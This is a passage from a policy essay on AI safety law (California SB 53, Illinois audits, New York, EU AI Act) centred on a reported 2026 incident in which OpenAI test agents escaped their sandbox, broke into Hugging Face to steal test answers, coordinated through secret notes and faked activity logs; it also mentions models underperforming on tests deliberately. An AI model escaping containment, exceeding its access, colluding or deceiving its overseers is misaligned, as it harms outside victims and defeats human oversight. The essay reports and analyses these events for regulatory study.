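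Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, although OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

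Some of the wording in OpenAI's framework protects the company. OpenAI promises to estimate risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable", and says it is still working out how to assess manipulation, so it would be hard to call a missing tier for manipulation a breach. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also does not include manipulation.

The complaint is much stronger on loss of control. OpenAI's framework states without qualification that the company estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and the Act requires the report on each model to summarise such assessments. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary, and if it made no assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework. Its best defence would be to show that it had published the same information under another heading.

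If each release counts as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. If each missing category counts separately, there would be 12 violations and the maximum would be $12 million. Assigning the tiers would probably have cost far less than either sum, so OpenAI must have believed it was complying, overlooked the duty or thought a penalty unlikely. The omission was public, but the attorney general still has to decide whether to sue, and a long case against a rich company could cost the state more than the $3 million it might recover. Neither complaint is publicly known to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

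Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the models that broke out in July. That incident fell outside SB 53's reporting and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California could have brought these claims before SB 53 existed, and they allow stronger remedies than that law does. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither.

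## The Hugging Face intrusion: a test harms an outsider

The incident that led to California's suit began as a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could hack. It gave agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, a collection of hacking problems. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do. To contain the agents, it relied on an isolated test environment with no route to the open internet.

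The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left one another secret notes, and that 700 joined in. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had not noticed the attack, and it traced the intrusion to its own test only after Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, a day after reporting that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

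The attack injured nobody, and the financial damage was limited. But the attack closely resembled Trout's example of a model still in testing that commits cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Hugging Face, a third party, had to find and stop the attack on its own.

Other cases soon became public. OpenAI's agents had also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Four nonprofit groups sued the leading developers in November, and their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

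### An inquiry on OpenAI's terms

In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the attack. OpenAI had invited them in, and released its own technical report the same day. The outside analysis was the fullest public account of what the agents did, but OpenAI set the terms. According to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, the company let three researchers into its offices for only a few days.

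Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says it began on 26 June. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. Their report therefore explains much more about the agents' behaviour than about why nobody at OpenAI stopped them.

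METR wants AI incidents to be investigated more like air crashes, where the manufacturer does not choose the investigators' questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR has already counted 44 incidents in which developers' agents faked results, escaped from tests or did things their users had not wanted. Without a law, each developer can still refuse or limit access.

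### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the New York and Illinois laws define the term identically. The definition covers four kinds of incident.

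| What happens | What else the law requires | The July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes a real disaster | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Far too little harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
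| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

The first three require physical injury or mass damage, so they leave out the warnings a government would most want. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help design a virus, this definition would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The state would probably learn of a disaster that killed 50 people without the developer's report.

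Only the clause on deception could cover the July intrusion, and each part of that clause is open to dispute. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found that the agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the deception much easier to establish.

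The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking on set problems, so Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED, however, treats the whole evaluation as excluded. In an earlier test of Mythos, Anthropic's model, a researcher dared a preliminary version to escape from its sealed-off environment. If Mythos had deceived Anthropic to do it, the exclusion would probably have applied, because the researcher had asked it to escape.

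The condition that the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an intrusion with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law describes. It is also reasonable to think that the intrusion meets the condition. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen, and the clause concerns the risk an incident reveals, however little damage it did. When hundreds of agents secretly cooperate to attack a company and falsify their own records, that is some evidence of such a risk.

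The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an incentive to decide that no report is due. Arnold and Llerena add that officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive or dangerous until they have the details that a report should supply. A developer that did report would have to provide little more than the date and a short summary, which is less than OpenAI's voluntary announcement contained.

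At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That was about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the office may have had less evidence of deception than there is now. The office later defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable.

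That is sensible for a theft of customers' passwords, which could happen to any firm. It is a poor reason to leave out an attack that a frontier model carried out with no human directing it, because the law was written partly to address that danger. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The laws that did apply

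The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, mainly punishes people who break in intentionally, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably have been a crime under the act. Hugging Face could in principle sue for its losses, but they may be too small to justify a long case, and a company that works with other AI developers may not want one.

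On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

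The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. A lasting ban could make the public less safe, because developers would release models without knowing how well the models could hack. A temporary halt is easier to defend, since it would give OpenAI a strong reason to repair its test environment quickly.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation at the end of September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. According to the California Department of Justice, he said that developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. The state can use a subpoena to demand far more than the short summary in an SB 53 report, but the company can resist it. The state says OpenAI replied with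 blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

### What California says OpenAI should have done

In Bonta's suit of 16 November, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were good at hacking and behaved unpredictably, and had warned for nearly a decade about cyberattacks that used AI. It alleges that OpenAI nevertheless removed the protections it builds into its public models and ran its tests in an environment that the models could escape.

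The state also says that OpenAI lacked proper monitoring. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also allegedly broke its internal policies.

If those allegations are true, the company knew of the danger rather than failing to imagine it, as people often do with low-probability hazards, and someone else suffered most of the harm. The state blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Askell and colleagues described this competitive pressure in their 2019 paper for OpenAI.

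The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safety precautions and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the danger to everyone who depends on the internet outweighs the tests' social value. A nuisance claim allows a court to act against a continuing danger, whereas a claim for damages usually requires that someone has already suffered a loss. The difference matters because OpenAI can answer that there are few known victims.

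The complaint asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It names two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business, so each violation could cost them $5,000 in total. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would be $400,000. Counting each of the more than 17,000 actions in the attack on Hugging Face would make them at least $85 million, and counting a million people misled by the company's assurances would make them $5 billion. At $5,000 per violation, the imaginary developer would need to expect at least 2,000 violations before the penalties matched the cost of its $10 million safeguard.

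The state also wants restitution, OpenAI's profits from any unlawful conduct, and court orders to change the company's practices. The orders could do more for safety than the penalties, because a judge could require proper isolation and monitoring before OpenAI runs another test. But the judge would need to settle technical questions that regulators have not answered yet.

OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published its own report and the independent one, strengthened its safeguards and kept cooperating with Bonta's office. The first point is a weak legal defence because courts can find a whole industry careless. In 1932, for example, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat owner responsible for having no working radios, although few tugs carried them.

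The point is stronger as an objection to the remedy. An order that binds only OpenAI would make its tests slower and more expensive while its rivals carried on as before. The nonprofit groups' suit avoids this problem by seeking orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

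Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time, and in July he had told KQED that SB 53 was a strong law. But the text of SB 1047, which was vetoed, supports much of his claim about the incident.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to tell the attorney general about an "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it. The term covered a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The July intrusion fits both descriptions. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require an injury, deception or proof that the behaviour happened outside a test designed to elicit it.

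The incident would still have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that stealing the answers to a test brought nobody closer to such a harm. The state could have replied that the agents had already attacked one outside company without permission and might attack a more important one next. The state's argument seems better, so the law would probably have required a report.

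It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its strictest duties, including the ban on going ahead despite an unreasonable risk, did not apply to a developer that was only training a model or reasonably evaluating it. The bill would have required OpenAI to have a way to shut its models down, but that does not help a company that does not know its agents have escaped.

The safety protocol and the yearly outside audit might have done more. An auditor checking the protocol could have asked whether anyone was watching the tests, and might have found the disconnected monitoring that the press described. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, makes a similar argument. But the first audits were not due until 2026, so an auditor might not have looked at the relevant tests before July.

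Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom in 2024 to oppose the bill. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, later told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so, and Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator. Newsom's office pointed to SB 53, which it said the state could update as threats changed.

### When the duty should begin

A duty that starts at a model's release would have come too late for Hugging Face. One of the models in the attack was unreleased, and the agents were in a test with fewer safeguards than the public version had. SB 53 covers models used internally, but only through precautions the developer chooses and confidential summaries it sends to the state.

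Medicines law regulates drug trials as well as drug sales, because trials can hurt the volunteers. Hacking tests for AI can also be dangerous, but the people at risk are outsiders who have not volunteered and do not know that a test is taking place.

A legal duty to test safely could be fairly simple. It could require that, before a developer removes a model's safeguards, someone outside the team running the test checks that the environment is isolated, and that a person with the power to stop the test watches it throughout. OpenAI says it is already building more isolated environments and stronger controls on its agents. The law would need to require the tests as well as the precautions. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the expense of the precautions by testing less, and would then know less about its own models.

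The Hugging Face intrusion also bears on Weil's proposal to make developers pay for a possible catastrophe after a small accident has revealed the danger. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. Weil's plan requires such warnings to be common, and the more than 80 losses of control suggest that they are. But most of those incidents may have injured nobody, so there may be no victim with a reason to sue. A jury also cannot award damages over an incident it never hears about, and the evidence of most testing incidents exists only inside the company.

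### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena would make companies report whatever is most likely to change what governments know about the dangers. That could include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security, even if nobody is hurt. They also want officials to have the power to update the list of reportable events and investigate serious ones. A simple addition would be any case where a model enters an outside computer system without permission. That would cover the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to decide whether the model had meant to deceive.

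The obvious cost is paperwork, but if OpenAI had to report 80 incidents at $20,000 each, it would spend $1.6 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Too many trivial reports would be a greater problem, because officials might miss the important ones. Arnold and Llerena would deal with this by asking for a short notice first and a fuller account later, or for periodic reports on less urgent events.

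Companies also have a reason to hide incidents. Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself, but a victim that didn't notice an attack couldn't announce it. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that outsiders would discover one in ten hidden incidents. By Shavell's rule, the penalty for hiding the incident would have to exceed $50 million, but SB 53's maximum is $1 million.

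A much smaller penalty could work if reporting were confidential. If a confidential report to the state cost the developer only $50,000, a penalty of just over $500,000 would be enough at the same odds. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine incidents and remove identifying details in some reports, so that the law does not punish a firm for finding its own mistakes. But too much secrecy would prevent outside experts from checking the official account, and those experts identified many of the right questions about the July attack within days. Victims would also need to know that someone had broken into their systems. The law could therefore keep reports of harmless failures confidential while requiring prompt notice to anyone affected by an incident.

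Arnold and Llerena also want states to share reports with the federal government, which knows more about national security. Some state laws limit what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. The attack has prompted bills in Congress, including one that would require companies to report when a model escapes containment.

OpenAI now supports stricter reporting too. It had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it publicly called for a stronger SB 53. The change may be sincere, and it also suits the company. OpenAI already faces subpoenas and lawsuits over incidents that it disclosed voluntarily, while a rival that disclosed nothing would face less legal scrutiny. Requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce that disadvantage.

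California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since the attack. The legislature's regular session ended on 31 August, less than six weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. When Bonta's office announced its subpoena, it mentioned two new AI laws, on companion chatbots for children and on toys with chatbots, but no change to SB 53. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company and injured nobody, the emergency office could still conclude that OpenAI had nothing to report.

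## Illinois: compulsory outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. California relies on developers to report on themselves. Capitol News Illinois quoted Pritzker warning that without such laws a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people". Economists call such costs externalities.

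As enacted, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Like SB 53, it lets each large developer write its own safety framework. Illinois cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and added a yearly audit.

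### What the auditor has to check

The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation and recommend better ways of complying. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out.

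The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe. If a framework lets the developer release a model that gives some help with biological weapons, and the developer follows the framework, the audit should find nothing wrong. The auditor also does not have to check that the developer has reported its critical safety incidents, because the duty to report them is in another section.

A developer can comply with the Act by following federal rules that Illinois officials have accepted as equivalent, but those rules must also require audits of incident reporting. California and New York do not require a federal substitute to include audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

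Even a narrow audit could settle some disputes. To resolve the Midas Project's second complaint, for example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether the company had assessed its models for loss of control.

### When the duties begin

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its final section. From that day, developers must publish reports on new models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and file a statement naming their owners and a contact. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) give the same starting date in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* and say that some duties follow in 2028. The law firm Cooley instead gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law.

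The duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes large after that has 90 days to hire an auditor, so a developer whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2028 would need one by about the start of April 2029. The Act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year and to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

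### Independence, access and publication

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. The audit report must name everyone who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee, and the Act does not prevent it from hiring a more agreeable firm the following year.

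The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The Act does not specify whether "materials" includes the model itself, or whether the auditor can interview staff. The developer may forbid note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can first make any redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the complete version. The audited company therefore edits the report that the state reads. But it must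 explain its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

### Penalties of $1 million, then $3 million

A large developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document owes up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. If an audit cost $2 million in fees and staff time, a developer that skipped its first one would still save $1 million after paying the maximum penalty, but skipping the next could leave it $1 million worse off.

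As in California, the penalties are too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise. Even if a $3 million penalty were certain, it would be far less than the $10 million a year that the hypothetical developer saves by leaving out its safeguard.

The audit could have more effect through the courts. Under negligence, the safeguard is worth $5 million a year to the developer if victims have an even chance of winning, or $8 million with the penalty. If an audit report showing that the safeguard was missing raised the victims' chance to nine in ten, the safeguard would be worth $9 million, or $12 million with the penalty, and the developer would buy it. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review how far legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers secret, applies to the audit process.

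### New York's missing auditor

New York nearly required audits first. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as introduced, would have made large developers hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement and whistleblower protections before the bill became law.

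Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed further changes that City & State New York (2025) described as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened before she signed the bill in December 2025. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text that the legislature passed in 2026 follows California closely.

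Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation now costs up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Under the original figures, after a first violation, the imaginary developer would have lost money on average by leaving out the $10 million safeguard whenever its chance of paying the $30 million penalty was above one in three.

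The final version of New York's law (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as the Illinois Act. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and demand further reports, powers that California's emergency office lacks. New York can therefore ask developers for more information without passing another law, but it has no independent check on whether the information is true.

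### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

An outside auditor is more independent than Boeing's delegates were, but usually wants to keep its customer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to test whether changing the auditors' incentives would make their reports more honest.

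The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the comparison group continued to choose their auditors, negotiate the price and pay them directly, and nobody verified the reports. The other plants had a new system with four changes, which J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* sets out:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
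- A common pool paid every auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees for each audit, or about $1,000 at the time.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that this might happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors earned extra money for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the researchers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit.

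The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a plant from the middle of the range to a level lower than about 58 per cent of plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Better information therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

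The four changes, apart from the extra pay, were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The Gujarat regulator later adopted random assignment and fixed fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

### The same features in Illinois

| Feature | New system in Gujarat | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | At random | By the developer |
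| Payment | A fixed fee from a common pool | By the developer, at a negotiated price that cannot depend on the result |
| Second check | A random 20 per cent of readings | None required |
| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | None |

Illinois has therefore kept the parts of the old Gujarat system that the experiment replaced. Its ban on tying the fee to the result is only a partial safeguard, because an auditor can still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable finding.

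Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report would end the contract, writing one would cost the auditor $5 million. If being caught in a false report would cost it $20 million of other business, lying is more profitable unless the chance of being caught is above one in four. Checking a random fifth of reports would not be enough, even if the checks caught every false report they covered. If a public body assigned and paid the auditors, a critical report would cost the auditor nothing, and even a small chance of being caught would make honesty more profitable.

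AI auditors may behave better than those in Gujarat. They will have a few famous clients and sign reports that journalists and rival experts will read closely, so a false report could ruin them. Illinois could still borrow some of the experiment's design. It already plans to charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the Act, and it could collect audit fees the same way. Random assignment would be harder with so few developers and auditors, because many pairs might have conflicts of interest, but a state office could choose each developer's auditor from those without a conflict.

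Repeating an auditor's work would also be harder than repeating a measurement of chimney smoke, because two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer had "substantially complied". To check an audit, the state would need at least the full report and the evidence behind it.

### What a thorough audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader audit than Illinois requires. It would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. The Illinois Act leaves out most of these social harms because it is about catastrophes. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from more demand for audits.

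Their auditors would examine the whole company, because it may never release a harmful model or may run a safe one on poorly protected computers. They would examine the model's internals and training, check how the company used its computing power, read the records of its safety decisions and interview staff. They would also choose their own measures of safety instead of accepting the company's.

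Audits can differ greatly in how much they prove, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and consider risks across the company. The two highest levels are meant to give enough confidence to rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods to reach them don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general start at the first level and that the most advanced reach the second soon.

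The Illinois Act doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be. Auditors have to examine the company's internal controls, which goes beyond testing a single model, but one auditor might inspect the records behind each claim while another mostly accepts the company's explanations. Both could report substantial compliance. Readers would have to compare the auditors' descriptions of their methods to see the difference, provided the developer had not redacted those descriptions.

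Auditors also have no agreed standards to apply. The Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial accounting, where auditors have detailed rules about what to check. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing needs meaningful safety standards and strong reasons to comply with them. They recommend a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. It would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

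Even good standards would not make every test reliable. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable models to be more likely to do badly on tests on purpose, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may not show that a model lacks them. Auditors could compare test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but they would need access to those records.

### Cost, supply, leaks and box-ticking

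Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, and that more reliable audits cost more. But a $2 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois requires to have one only 0.4 per cent of its revenue, and the leading developers a much smaller share. When companies are racing to release models, delay is usually more expensive than the fee, but the Illinois audit causes little delay because developers can release models without waiting for the auditor. The drawback is that a model might be on sale for months before an auditor looks at how the company assessed it. Compulsory audits also prevent careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones by avoiding the expense.

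The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious objection. The people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that build them, or recently did. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract specialist work, and that people wait for a set period before moving between developers and auditors. Illinois requires expertise but no waiting period. DLA Piper reports that a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee auditors, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Licensing could exclude incompetent auditors, but it would worsen the shortage if the licensing tests were too demanding at first.

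Developers also worry that auditors might leak secrets, and a leak about a model's weaknesses could help criminals as well as competitors. But companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. The Illinois rules on copying and note-taking are a reasonable precaution if the auditor can still see everything that matters. A developer could also use those rules to obstruct an awkward inquiry. OpenAI's limits on the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack show why auditors need a legal right of access. The Act gives them that right but does not specify how they could enforce it if the developer refused.

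The objection that audits will become a box-ticking exercise is the hardest to answer in Illinois, because the developer writes the promises that the auditor checks. OpenAI's framework, for example, promises an estimate only where the company finds it appropriate. An auditor could check whether the company had a reason for omitting one, but would have little basis for calling the promise too weak. Changes to a system can also make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn. They recommend fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

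New York may address weak promises before Illinois does. In May 2026, Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill in the New York State Senate that would require the state's new AI office to adopt minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. If Illinois adopted similar standards, an auditor could report that a company had followed its own framework but broken the law because the framework fell below the minimum.

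## The European Union: duties in advance and liability afterwards

The European Union (EU) already sets minimum duties for AI developers by law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires testing and precautions in advance. A new product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will make it easier for injured people to claim damages afterwards. The two laws reinforce each other because a developer that breaks a safety rule becomes easier to sue.

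### Borrowed from toys and lifts

EU law has regulated toys, lifts, medical devices and many other products in much the same way for decades. Legislators set broad safety requirements, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and the maker must show before sale that its product conforms. For some products, an approved outside inspector, called a notified body, does part of the checking. A conforming product carries the CE mark, and national authorities can order an unsafe one off the market.

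The AI Act applies this system to "high-risk" AI. The category includes AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a lift, and AI for sensitive purposes, such as recognising faces, choosing job applicants or policing. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out who assesses each kind.

| High-risk use | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
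| Biometrics, where the maker has fully applied official standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
| Biometrics, where it has not | A notified body |
| Other sensitive uses, such as hiring | The maker |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A notified body examines the maker's quality system and its technical file. The maker can choose any notified body, the arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority does the assessment instead.

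A maker that substantially changes a system has to repeat the assessment, unless the system keeps learning after sale and the maker planned and documented the changes in advance.

A maker that follows the official standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must treat its product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. But the standards for AI were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce them, so in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start date for sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

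Even then, the duties will not cover every system on sale. A hiring tool that first goes on the market in November 2027 can stay there without an assessment as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives makers a reason to release products shortly before the deadline and to avoid major improvements afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

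### Duties for the most capable models

Assessing one use at a time doesn't suit a general-purpose model, which can write a poem for one customer and search for security holes for another. The Act therefore has separate rules for these models, with stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current text.

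The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model trained with less computing in the group because of its abilities, which largely addresses Newsom's complaint about fixed thresholds.

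Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the machines they run on from cyberattacks.

A developer does not need official approval before release. But the law itself requires developers to reduce risks, so a developer can't comply just by keeping a weak promise, as it could under California's transparency law. The Commission can decide that a precaution was inadequate even if the developer did everything it said it would.

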